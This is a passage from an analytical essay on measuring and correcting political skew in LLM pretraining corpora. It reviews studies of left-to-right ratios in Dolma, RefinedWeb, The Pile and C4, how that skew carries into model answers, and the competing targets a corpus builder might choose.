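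They conclude that these classifiers help mainly by removing noise. A page scores high partly because it differs from the crawl, which is full of junk. This partly supports the builders, since removing spam loses no political content worth keeping. But it doesn't make the filters neutral. A filter that keeps one page in ten removes far more than spam, and the same researchers suspect that the classifiers' scores reflect style and subject more than quality. The choice of reference text also affects the outcome. When they used a collection of mathematical web pages, very strict selection lowered accuracy, presumably because the remaining text was too specialised.

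Builders can also set the share of politics themselves instead of leaving it to a classifier. Wettig and colleagues chose a mix of topics and formats to do well on two benchmarks, then picked pages at random within each group. The resulting model averaged 54.6%, slightly better than FineWeb-Edu's selection. When they set the mix first and then used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to pick pages within each group, the average rose to 56.2%. A builder who works this way has to write down how much politics and how much news the corpus should contain, and an auditor can read those figures. The classifier would still decide which political pages fill the quota, so the auditor would need to measure relative survival among those pages separately.

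## The political make-up of finished corpora

Nobody seems to have published a count of left- and right-leaning text before and after each step of a pipeline, but several teams have labelled the text in finished corpora. Ceron and colleagues did the largest count, first posted in September 2025 and since revised. The latest version covers RefinedWeb, The Pile, Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3. Olmo 3 trains on Dolma 3 first and then on Dolmino 3, which is smaller and more heavily selected.

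The team drew random documents from each corpus by reservoir sampling, which avoids holding the whole corpus in memory. To draw 200,000 documents, a program first keeps the first 200,000 it reads. After that, the nth document in the corpus has a 200,000/n chance of replacing a randomly chosen document in the sample. This gives every document the same chance of selection. Two language models then labelled each sampled document as left, right or neutral.

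| Corpus | Left share of partisan documents | Right share | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolmino 3 | 62% | 38% | 1.66 |
| Dolma 3 | 64% | 36% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | 69% | 31% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 72% | 28% | 2.55 |

These are shares of the partisan documents only. In Dolma 3 as a whole, a little under 4% of documents are left-leaning and a little over 2% right-leaning. The Dolma 3 sample had about 474,000 documents, so chance would move its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents by only 2% or 3% if the documents were independent. Classifier errors matter more and probably make most web corpora look less left-leaning than they are.

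These ratios are for documents, and ratios for words could differ. If left-leaning documents in Dolma 3 averaged 900 words and right-leaning ones 700, the ratio in words would be 1.77 × 900/700 = 2.28.

### Why the first version's ratios were higher

The first version examined the corpora behind Olmo 2, the previous generation of models, and reported between 3 and 12 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. People still quote that range. The upper end came from a set of instructions and answers used to fine-tune the model after pretraining, in which the classifier found 2,863 left-leaning documents and 242 right-leaning ones. In Olmo 2's pretraining text, the ratio was 2.75 to one in its version of Dolma and 3.12 to one in its version of Dolmino.

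That leaves a drop from 2.75 to 1.77 between the two generations of Dolma. Both the corpus and the classifier changed. The first version used a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, and the latest uses Qwen and Gemma together. The NewsLean articles, which people had labelled, can be used to estimate the effect of changing the classifier. The number of articles a classifier labels left is the true number times recall divided by precision. For the older classifier, that gives 1,148 × 0.66/0.65 = 1,166 left and 627 × 0.66/0.72 = 575 right, a ratio of 2.03. For the newer pair, it gives 816 and 588, a ratio of 1.39. The true ratio is 1.83. The comparison is rough because the newer test included fewer neutral articles, but it suggests that changing the classifier could shrink a ratio by about a third. Applied to 2.75, that reduction gives 1.88, which would account for most of the drop to 1.77.

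Other evidence, however, suggests that the text of Dolma itself became more balanced. An intermediate version of the paper, which still used the older classifier, added RefinedWeb and The Pile and gave 2.3 as the lowest ratio for any corpus. That figure must belong to one of those two, since all the Olmo 2 ratios were higher. Their latest ratios are 2.27 and 2.55. Assuming the team relabelled both, the new classifier left the ratio for at least one of them about the same or raised it.

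I don't think the published figures are enough to tell which explanation is right. Running both classifiers on the same few thousand documents from each generation of Dolma would probably show which is right. Until someone does this, an auditor shouldn't cite the drop as proof that newer curation is fairer, or compare a ratio from one version of the paper with a ratio from another.

### Agreement between corpora

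Ceron and colleagues also labelled the stance of documents on eight policies. The figures below are the number of left-position documents per right-position document, calculated from their document counts and their convention for which stance counts as left.

| Policy | Dolma (Olmo 2) | Dolmino (Olmo 2) | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
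| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Budget restraint | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Social welfare | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Free-market policy | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Open foreign policy | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Limits on migration | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Law and order | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The left position is more common on every topic, but the skew is small on migration and large on the environment. A single ratio for the corpus hides this difference. The convention is also questionable for budgets, as the team acknowledged in an earlier version, because a left-wing government may raise taxes to cut a deficit.

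The pattern is similar in every corpus. When the team compared the stance scores of RefinedWeb, The Pile, Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 in pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.93 to 0.997 and averaged 0.96. The team infers that filtering and curation do little to distort the political content of pretraining data.

This inference is weak, mainly because the four corpora were built from different snapshots and sources rather than filtered from a single labelled pool, and nobody has labelled the text that their builders threw away. If every pipeline removed the same kind of political text, the results would agree and the comparison would not reveal the removal.

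A correlation can also stay high when a filter removes many documents from one side, because it measures whether the policies keep their relative positions. Suppose a new filter deleted a third of the left-position documents on every policy in the RefinedWeb counts and no right-position ones. Relative survival would be 0.67, a large tilt, but the correlation between the stance scores before and after would still be 0.93, about the same as for the least similar pair in the paper. If the filter deleted a fifth of the left-position documents instead, the correlation would be 0.99.

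The team's own tests also found significant differences in 15 of 32 comparisons. Each comparison set The Pile or RefinedWeb against one of the two Olmo 3 corpora on the strength of one stance. The differences were significant in all four comparisons on foreign policy and all four on free-market policy, but in none of those on budgets or law and order.

The best evidence for their view is the correlation of 0.997 between RefinedWeb and The Pile. RefinedWeb contains only filtered web pages, while less than a fifth of The Pile comes from Common Crawl. Such close agreement between corpora built so differently suggests that much of the pattern comes from English-language text in general rather than from one builder's filters. Curation is unlikely to have created the lean towards environmental protection in both. But auditors need to know whether a filter changes the ratio by 10% or 50%, and they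 can't work that out from similar patterns across corpora.

### The check by outlet

To test their classifier, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from news outlets with known political leanings. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% of these documents in RefinedWeb, 84.6% in Dolma 3 and 79.9% in Dolmino 3.

Left-leaning outlets make up 79% of the list (74 of 94), so a fairer measure is the average left-leaning outlet's output divided by the average right-leaning outlet's. For RefinedWeb, this ratio is (85.9/74)/(14.1/20) = 1.65. It is 1.49 for Dolma 3 and 1.07 for Dolmino 3, where the two averages are nearly equal. An earlier version of the paper made an equivalent correction by weighting the outlets, which lowered the left-leaning share in RefinedWeb to 62%.

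The labels for outlets exaggerate the lean as well. The team labeled an outlet left-leaning if NewsLean held more left-leaning than right-leaning articles from it. The average outlet has 47 articles, so one with eight left-leaning, seven right-leaning and 32 neutral articles counts as left-leaning. As a result, the collection has 1.8 left-leaning articles for each right-leaning one, but 3.7 left-leaning outlets for each right-leaning one. Most of what the "left-leaning" outlets publish is neutral, as are 60% of all articles in NewsLean.

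The check is still useful for ranking the corpora. Outlet counts and the classifier, which was not given the addresses, both place RefinedWeb furthest left, followed by Dolma 3 and then Dolmino 3. Both methods also place Dolmino to the left of Dolma in the Olmo 2 corpora. The order is probably right, though the sizes of the ratios are uncertain.

### The broader mix and the more filtered one

Dolma and Dolmino are the closest thing in this data to a before-and-after comparison, because the same institute builds both and selects more strictly for Dolmino. If stricter selection favoured one side, the ratio should change in the same direction each time, but Dolmino's ratio is 13% higher than Dolma's in Olmo 2 (3.12 against 2.75) and 6% lower in Olmo 3 (1.66 against 1.77).

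Chance doesn't explain the rise in Olmo 2. With 17,434 partisan documents sampled from Dolma and 13,911 from Dolmino, the 95% interval for the increase is 8% to 19%, assuming documents are independent. The fall in Olmo 3 is smaller, and a few large sites could explain it.

The mixes differ in their sources as well as in how strictly the builders filtered them. Both versions of Dolmino add material such as mathematics and question-and-answer text to selected web pages, but the two versions are very different from each other. Documents from the listed news outlets made up 1.0% of Dolma and 1.5% of Dolmino in Olmo 2, but 1.3% of Dolma and only about 0.1% of Dolmino in Olmo 3. Because Olmo 3's Dolmino leaves out nearly all mainstream news, it is weak evidence of how a quality filter affects news.

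The lean also changed more on individual policies than it did overall. In Olmo 2, Dolmino leaned further left than Dolma on law and order (2.2 against 1.4) and the environment (4.8 against 4.0), but less far left on social welfare (1.9 against 3.3) and free-market policy (2.4 against 3.1). An audit that reported only the overall rise of 13% would miss the fall of over 40% on social welfare.

To isolate the filter's effect, someone would have to label the web pages that were candidates for Dolmino and compare those the builders selected with those they rejected. This is feasible because the institute publishes its data and code.

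### C4, topic by topic

A separate audit of C4, *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), by researchers at three South Korean universities, examined 15 politically sensitive topics in the corpus. A language model labelled the texts for general political orientation and for stance on the topic. It did this while playing several personas with different outlooks, which is meant to keep a single viewpoint from deciding every label.

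The researchers used equivalence tests, which suit a question about balance better than ordinary significance tests. If 52 of 100 partisan texts on a topic lean left, a significance test finds no significant difference from 50%, but that may only mean the sample is too small. An equivalence test sets a margin around 50%, such as five points either way, and the topic counts as balanced only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. For 52 out of 100, the interval runs from about 44% to 60%, which is too wide to establish balance. For 520 out of 1,000, it narrows to about 49.4% to 54.6%, which fits within the margin. The researchers also corrected for testing many topics, since 15 independent tests at the 5% level would otherwise produce at least one false alarm more than half the time.

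They found a strong progressive lean on social and cultural subjects, including gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights, while economic topics were fairly balanced. The social result agrees with the figures for liberal society above. The economic result fits less well with RefinedWeb, where documents against free-market policy outnumber those in favour by almost three to one. The text itself may differ, because the corpora come from different crawls and the topics don't match exactly. The labels may also be responsible. A model that labels criticism of a company's prices as opposition to free markets will make newspaper coverage of the economy look more left-leaning than it is.

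C4's list of blocked words removed many pages on LGBTQ rights, but the pages that remained still leaned progressive on the subject, assuming the researchers used the standard version of C4. Nobody has labelled the deleted pages for stance, so it is unknown whether the list weakened or strengthened that lean.

The political audit *Beyond the pale* (2026) examines how much extremist speech training data contains. This is separate from the balance of left and right, since two corpora with the same left-to-right ratio could contain very different amounts of extremist speech.

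### Topics and associations

To learn what the partisan documents cover, Ceron and colleagues took up to 3,000 left-leaning and 3,000 right-leaning documents from each dataset, grouped them by similarity of meaning, and listed the 20 most common topics on each side. In Dolma 3, 16 of the 20 topics were the same on both sides. Left- and right-leaning documents both cover presidential elections, courts and police, climate change, schools, China and Israel.

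The four topics found only on the left-leaning list were LGBTQ and Black communities, energy and affordable housing, gender equality, and racism on social media. The four found only on the right-leaning list were internet regulation, markets and prices, taxes in Congress, and Christianity. In The Pile, the right-leaning list also had guns, schools, and a topic combining criminal law with abortion, and the left-leaning one had universities, farming and renewable energy. A topic that ranks 20th on one side and 21st on the other counts as exclusive to the first, so these differences are less absolute than they look. The paper's entry for RefinedWeb is identical to the entry for one of the fine-tuning sets and shows no difference between the sides. It is probably a copying error, so auditors should leave it out.

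The two sides cover many of the same topics, so much of the difference between them must lie in how they write about those topics. Part of this difference is the type of source. The first version of the paper found that more of the right-leaning text came from blogs and more of the left-leaning text from news outlets. If that holds generally, filters that select by format will shift the political balance even if they don't respond to political content. The DCLM classifier kept a much smaller share of news articles than of personal blogs, so it would have favoured right-leaning text.

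The word pairs that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted in FineWeb are closer to direct evidence of framing. On sites with left-wing audiences, "union" appeared unusually often with "workers", "indigenous" with "communities", and "people" with "color". On sites with right-wing audiences, "faith" appeared unusually often with "God", and "pro" with "life".

| Word | Typical neighbours, left-wing audience | Typical neighbours, right-wing audience |
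|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ | Tennessee, rhetoric, safe | children, agenda, Christian |
| Muslim | Hindu, United, Americans | Islamic, world, Brotherhood |
| Young | people, women, Black | God, church, men |
| Old | Black, scholar, Jewish | Testament, God, Biden |

The first two rows probably reflect framing. "Agenda" beside "LGBTQ" suggests a political campaign, and "safe" suggests a group in need of protection. "Brotherhood" beside "Muslim" must often refer to the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, so right-wing sites seem to discuss Muslims more often in connection with organised politics abroad. "Old" beside "Testament" is just the name of a book. Other pairs reflect grammar. "Abortion" is typical beside "women" on the left and beside "woman" on the right, so a reader who saw only one of those lists could easily conclude that only one side connects the two subjects.

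The researchers drew the same number of sentences from each side, so their lists show how each side writes but not which associations appear more often in training data, which also depends on how many documents each side contributes. Suppose a corpus has 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, but a right-leaning document is five times as likely to discuss Christianity. The corpus would then contain 5/1.77 ≈ 2.8 times as many right-leaning documents about Christianity as left-leaning ones. A model trained on a corpus that leans left overall can therefore learn mostly right-leaning associations on some subjects.

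### Over-represented compared with what?

Whether any of these corpora has too much left-leaning text depends on the baseline. An even split is a reasonable stand-in for American voters, who divided almost equally in the 2024 presidential election. Compared with an even split, left-leaning text is over-represented in all four corpora that Ceron and colleagues measured, by factors of 1.66 to 2.55. In C4, it is over-represented on social questions but hardly at all on economic ones.

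Dolma 3 appears to lean further left than popular American journalism. The classifier puts its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning content at 1.77 and would have put the NewsLean news articles at about 1.39, so Dolma 3's ratio is 1.27 times theirs. Human labels give NewsLean a ratio of 1.83, and comparing that figure with the classifier's result for Dolma 3 would hide the difference. I would trust the direction of the difference more than its size, because NewsLean has only a few thousand articles from 2019 and the classifier may make different mistakes on blogs and forums.

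| Corpus | Compared with an even split | Compared with NewsLean articles | Compared with equal output per outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolmino 3 | 1.66 | 1.2 | 1.07 |
| Dolma 3 | 1.77 | 1.3 | 1.49 |
| RefinedWeb | 2.27 | 1.6 | 1.65 |
| The Pile | 2.55 | 1.8 | (no page addresses) |

Every figure is above 1, so left-leaning text is over-represented, but Dolmino 3's excess nearly disappears when the baseline assumes that every outlet publishes the same amount.

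FineWeb appears to contradict the rest. Using MBFC's ratings, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a left-to-right ratio of 0.90 in its 2025 release, which means its partisan news leans slightly right by volume. The difference arises at least partly because the studies define "left" differently. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti count only clearly partisan outlets, so a newspaper rated just left of centre probably falls in the middle, whereas it would count as left under Ceron and colleagues' outlet list. Left-leaning outlets are still over-represented in FineWeb if the baseline is MBFC's full list, where right-leaning outlets outnumber them by about two to one. On that baseline, the average left-leaning outlet supplies 0.90/0.48 = 1.9 times as much of FineWeb as the average right-leaning one.

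For readership, no figure exists for any of these corpora, since nobody has matched their political text to what people actually read.

Measuring how curation changes a corpus's political balance requires the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text in the original crawl, which nobody has published. Labelling a random sample of the unfiltered crawl snapshots behind RefinedWeb would provide an estimate for that corpus and take no more work than labelling the finished corpus did.

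## From the corpus to what models say

An auditor who finds that a filter has shifted the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text doesn't know whether users of the model would notice. Suppose a filter lowers the ratio from 2.0 to 1.6, so that left-leaning text falls from 67% of partisan documents to 62%. If a model's answers leaned left and right in the same proportion as its training text, about five answers in a hundred would change. But a model that gives nearly the same answer every time it is asked a question might not change at all, or might change its answers only on questions where the text was almost evenly split. Researchers have studied this by comparing models' stances with those of their training text, and by adding political text to a model's training.

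### Correlations over eight policies

Ceron and colleagues tested models with 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. They put each statement in six wordings, paired each wording with 12 instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each pair, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. Averaging the answers gives each model a score for each of eight policies, from −1 (always opposes it) to 1 (always supports it). The stance score for documents uses the same scale, so the two can be correlated.

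| Model | Training text | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, fine-tuned | Fine-tuning data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

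The average of 0.88 includes a final version of Olmo 3, which also scores 0.93. Five of the seven pairs in that average involve Olmo 3, so the evidence comes from only three model families.

Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, one per policy, so it has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. Pythia's, at 0.66, falls just short, though it would have been significant with ten policies. Ceron and colleagues attribute the result to Pythia's many invalid answers, which is plausible because noise weakens a correlation. If only 56% of the variation in Pythia's scores reflected real stances, a true correlation of 0.88 would appear as 0.66. Pythia's result is therefore compatible with either a strong link to its training text or no link at all.

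The high correlations are also less informative than they look, because of how the policies are worded. Supporting four of them, such as environmental protection, counts as left, and supporting the other four, such as limits on migration, counts as right. If a corpus and a model both lean left, both will score higher on the first four than on the others, and this alone produces a high correlation. A model that gave the left-leaning answer to every question with equal force would have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb counts from the previous section, slightly higher than Falcon's.

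Reversing the scores for the four right-worded policies, so that a positive number always means left, would remove this effect. The correlation would then measure whether a model leans furthest left on the policies where its corpus does. The published results contain one hint that models might do this, which is that most of the corpora have their weakest stance on law and order, and most of the models have hardly any stance on it.

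The correlations also can't show that a model reflects its own corpus rather than English text in general. The stances of RefinedWeb and The Pile correlate at 0.997, so Falcon's correlation with The Pile, which its builders didn't use, must lie between 0.84 and 0.91. Swapping the two corpora would have given Ceron and colleagues nearly the same result.

The useful comparison for an audit is between models whose corpora lean by different amounts, but three families are too few for that. The clearest difference among them is also the opposite of what their corpora would lead one to expect. The Pile has the highest left-to-right ratio of the pretraining corpora, but Pythia, which was trained on it, is the only model that slightly supports limits on migration. This may be because Pythia's answers are noisy.

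### Supreme Court cases

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 32 questions based on US Supreme Court cases, such as whether states could ban in-person worship during the pandemic. They asked each model every question 30 times. They then searched five corpora for documents about each case and had a language model score how strongly each document supported the Court's decision.

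Only two of the models, both chat versions of the first OLMo, could be matched with their exact pretraining corpus, Dolma. Their correlations with it were 0.57 and 0.63, lower than the correlations for eight policies but based on four times as many data points. The 0.63 correlation has a 95% interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.80 and means that the corpus accounts for about 40% of the variation in the model's answers.

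A shared left lean explains this result less well. The survey that supplied the questions also recorded the views of Democrats and Republicans, and if OLMo and Dolma agreed only because both lean left, OLMo's answers should also have tracked the Democrats' answers. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two. But the answers of GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose training data are secret, also correlated significantly with Dolma. The study is therefore better evidence that models reflect the kind of text found in web corpora than that they reflect one particular corpus.

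Both studies make the model choose a side. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models can answer differently when they can respond freely, as in most conversations.

### Adding political text

An experiment can separate the effect of the text from other differences between models. In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues further trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally shifted towards the leaning of the added text, though most of the shifts were small. Both models date from 2019, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size today.

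Waight and colleagues ran a more careful version with Chinese news. They started from Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its training separately on three sets of documents:

- newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, after removing pages that overlapped with state-coordinated text

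The second set controls for the subject and for the general tone of Chinese newspapers, and the third for the effect of learning more Chinese. Every version then received the same short fine-tuning, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 Chinese-language questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the fine-tuning.

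After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model's answer was more favourable to China's government in almost 80% of comparisons. According to the project's web page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, 50% would mean no difference. Both control sets also raised the rate, but by less. The gap between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative result because it shows that the scripts had an effect beyond that of Chinese news on similar subjects.

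The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, but some differences were large. The original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democracy. The main result also held for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Translating the fine-tuning examples into Chinese weakened the result.

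The 80% shouldn't be applied to a filter. The model was trained on at most 512 tokens of each article, so the 6,400 articles come to no more than 3.3 million tokens, compared with two trillion in Llama 2's original training. But the model was trained on nothing else during that stretch, which came near the end of training, and Waight and colleagues point out that later text probably has more influence. A filter that moves the left-to-right ratio from 2.0 to 1.6 makes a much smaller change, spread over the whole of training, in a language where the training data contains a great deal of text from both sides.

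Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence on models when they publish a lot, use consistent phrasing, and write in a language that is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. Chinese state media meet most of these conditions. An American party or newspaper chain writes in English, the most plentiful language on the web, so its influence per article is probably lower.

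Evidence from commercial models is consistent with the experiment but less direct. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, nine human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75% of the time, compared with 53% for questions on other subjects. The team also compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about that country tended to be in its own language relative to English. These comparisons are between whole languages, which differ in far more than state control of the press.

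### Copies and memorisation

A model learns different things from many copies of one article than from many different articles that make the same case, even when both make up the same share of the corpus. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each word in a passage slightly more probable given the words before it. A thousand different articles in favour of a rent cap share a subject and a conclusion, so training reinforces those. A thousand copies of one article also reinforce its exact wording, and the model may learn to recite it.

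A model's memorisation of a passage rises faster than the number of copies in its training data. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models reproduced a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If the same curve holds for smaller numbers, five copies of the Ohio newspaper's rent story that survived deduplication would take up five times as much of the corpus as one copy, but the model would reproduce the story about 125 times as often.

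Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised state media. They selected 1,000 sequences of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the original. The five GPT and Claude models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the sequences, including near-copies. These rates were at least as high as those for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The rates for state-coordinated sequences fell by about half under a stricter definition of a near-copy.

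Official language is formulaic, so the models might have guessed the endings. To check this, the team looked up how each ten-word opening continued in a large sample of web pages. They found only one continuation for 44% of the ordinary phrases and 6% of the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, so memorisation is the better explanation.

The test is good evidence that this text reached the training data of companies that don't publish their corpora. It doesn't mean the models had memorised up to 10% of Chinese state media, because the team deliberately chose phrases that were likely to be repeated.

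A model can also recite a text without adopting its position. For example, it can complete a politician's slogan and still criticise the politician when asked. But memorised wording can bring its framing into an answer. The Llama model that denied China was an autocracy explained that the system "fully reflects people's democracy", an official phrase.

Repeated text also matters more when it is concentrated in one subject. In CulturaX, for example, state-coordinated text was concentrated in documents about Chinese leaders and institutions. When a model is asked about one of those leaders, the text's share of documents on that subject is probably a better guide to its influence than its share of the whole corpus. An auditor should therefore report the share of copied text both by subject and for the whole corpus.

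### Does later training set the politics?

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers (fine-tuning) and then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). If these stages determine a model's politics, filtering web text may hardly matter.

The post-training data for Olmo 3 lean further left than any of the pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues measured. The fine-tuning set has 6.28 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, and the preference set has 4.46. The classifier labelled only 2.6% of the fine-tuning documents and 2.3% of the preference documents as politically left or right. Stances in the fine-tuning data were significantly stronger than those in the combined pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies, and stances in the preference data were significantly stronger on three.

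The main evidence against this explanation is that Olmo 3's base model, which wasn't trained on any of these data, already leaned in the same directions as the later versions. Its stances are weaker, though, and on two of the eight policies they aren't statistically significant. Base models often fail to follow instructions, so some of this weakness may come from the test rather than from the model's politics.

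Most likely, pretraining gives Olmo 3 its political lean and later training makes its answers stronger and more consistent. But Olmo 3 is a poor test of which stage matters more, because all of its data lean the same way. A better test would fine-tune the same base model on balanced or right-leaning examples and measure how much of the original lean remained.

Other evidence suggests that later training can erase what a model learned earlier. Graf and colleagues trained small models from scratch on data containing a small amount of text that favoured one brand over a rival. Most of the resulting preference disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning, especially in the larger models. A political lean spread across millions of documents may last longer than a preference learned from a few dozen examples, but a tilt in the base model may still not persist in the finished one.

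Xu and colleagues found no significant link between OLMo's answers and its later training data. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because only 15 of the 32 court cases had any relevant documents in the fine-tuning set and only 10 had any in the preference set.

### Testing a filter directly

None of these studies trains models from scratch on differently filtered text and then compares their political answers. Ceron and colleagues leave the effect of changing the training data to future work. The experiment by Graf and colleagues comes closest in design, but it studied brands rather than politics, and it added text instead of filtering it.

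Such a test is affordable at a small scale. A researcher could repeat the experiment in which Wettig and colleagues trained billion-parameter models with and without a quality classifier, adding a political test. Models of that size answer opinion questions badly, so it would be better to compare the probabilities they assign to paired sentences, such as "a cap on rents would help tenants" and "a cap on rents would hurt tenants".

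The test would need many such pairs. Suppose the model without the filter gives the left-leaning sentence the higher probability in 60% of pairs, and the filter changes this by five points. If the two models' results were independent, the researcher would need about 1,500 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The models would probably agree on most pairs, though, which would reduce the number needed. The researcher should also train each version several times from different random starting points, since two models can differ by a few points even when their training text is identical. Fine-tuning all the models in the same way would show whether a difference caused by the filter remains in the kind of model people use.

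## Choosing a target and correcting a skew

Dolma 3 has about 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Whether its builders should correct that ratio depends on what they think a corpus should contain, and people have given at least five conflicting answers to that question.

### Five targets

An advantage of giving left and right equal weight is that nobody has to judge which side is correct. Rozado (2025) argues for something close to this in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Rozado wants AI systems to get facts right and to stay neutral on lawful questions of value that divide people by party. This standard applies to a model's answers, so a developer might meet it in later training without changing the corpus. But a developer who thinks that answers follow the training text would want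 similar amounts of text from each side.

A builder can aim to represent political views in proportion to how common they are among the public, because a model that everybody uses should learn from everybody, including people in the centre. The builder then has to pick which country's public to use and accept that some widely held beliefs are false.

A third group wants training data to match the open web. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe Common Crawl's stated aim as capturing part of the web as it is and leaving curation to others. They compared a billion tokens of a recent crawl with the million most visited sites and found a similar mix of topics and languages, though the crawl had less adult content and more German. Builders who copy the web's mix don't have to make political judgements, but they give the most weight to whoever publishes the most. They also can't copy it fully, because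 that would mean training on all the spam, which nobody wants.

People who favor weighting text by factual reliability reason that a model learns falsehoods from false text, whichever political side wrote it. They would accept a corpus that leans toward one side if that side publishes more accurate text.

Ceron and colleagues want a corpus's composition to be "documented and legible", so that others can trace a model's behaviour to it, but they don't want the composition corrected. They consider real neutrality unreachable, and they warn that giving every opinion an equal chance could mean including defences of Nazism, which some constitutions forbid. Rozado's restriction to lawful views would exclude such defences in Germany but not in the United States, where they are mostly legal. Disclosure also doesn't settle which mix a builder should choose, and the builder has to choose one before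 there is anything to disclose.

### One corpus, five verdicts

Suppose that a corpus contains 20,000 political documents, and that its filters kept left, centre and right at the same rate.

| | Left | Centre | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 6,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1.5 |
| Of which from reliable outlets | 5,000 | 9,000 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| Public opinion | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

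| Target | Verdict | Cut needed to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Too far left | 2,000 left |
| Proportion to the public | Too much centre, too little right | 3,000 left, 7,000 centre |
| Fidelity to the crawl | Passes | None |
| Reliable outlets only | 4,000 documents fail | 1,000 left, 1,000 centre, 2,000 right |
| Disclosure | Passes if the builder publishes the counts | None |

Left-leaning text makes up 30% of the corpus, exactly the left's share of the public, but meeting the public-opinion target by deletion would still mean removing half the documents, because the other two shares don't match. The equal-weight and reliability targets move the ratio in opposite directions, to 1.0 and 2.5 respectively. A builder who calls a corpus "free of political bias" could have any of the five targets in mind, so an auditor should ask which one before choosing a baseline.

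### Balance against reliability

In the example, half of the right-leaning documents come from unreliable outlets, compared with a sixth of the left-leaning ones. The numbers are invented, but ratings of real American outlets follow the same pattern, and people disagree about why.

Conservative critics say the raters mark down outlets whose politics they dislike. In 2024, Republicans in the House of Representatives opened an inquiry into NewsGuard, which replies that it applies the same apolitical criteria to every site. Some evidence supports the critics. Media Bias/Fact Check rates both slant and accuracy, so one judgement can influence the other. Using language models as raters makes the problem worse, since most of the models Yang and Menczer tested rated left-leaning sources more generously than human experts did.

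The best evidence against the critics comes from a 2024 study in *Nature* by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues. They found that Twitter users who had posted pro-Trump hashtags shared more links to low-quality news sites than users who had posted pro-Biden ones. This held when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites, and even when only Republicans did, so liberal raters can't explain the whole pattern. But the study measured what people shared, and the quality gap may be smaller in the text that outlets publish.

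Selecting for truth might also shift a model's politics, even when the data have nothing to do with politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which developers use in preference training to score possible answers. They took four sets of true and false statements, covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge, and removed the little political content they could find, about 2% of one set and under 1% of the others. They trained three sizes of Pythia on each set, then had each model score 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

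Left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of 12 cases, and the gap usually grew with model size. They did best on labour unions, climate and energy, but right-leaning statements did better on taxes and the death penalty.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether the truthful statements and the left-leaning ones merely shared stylistic features, such as fewer negations. A simple model that uses only short sequences of words reproduced the lean for the one dataset that language models had written, but not for the other three. Several other explanations remain possible. On climate, the left-leaning statement may often be closer to the scientific consensus. GPT-3.5 wrote all the pairs and may have written better arguments for the left. Pythia was trained on The Pile, which leans left, so the models may have already learned the association from it.

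Because so many explanations remain open, the result is weak evidence that truth leans left and equally weak evidence that truthfulness data are slanted. It is a good reason to compare the shares of left- and right-leaning text that pass any new accuracy filter, even one trained on chemistry questions.

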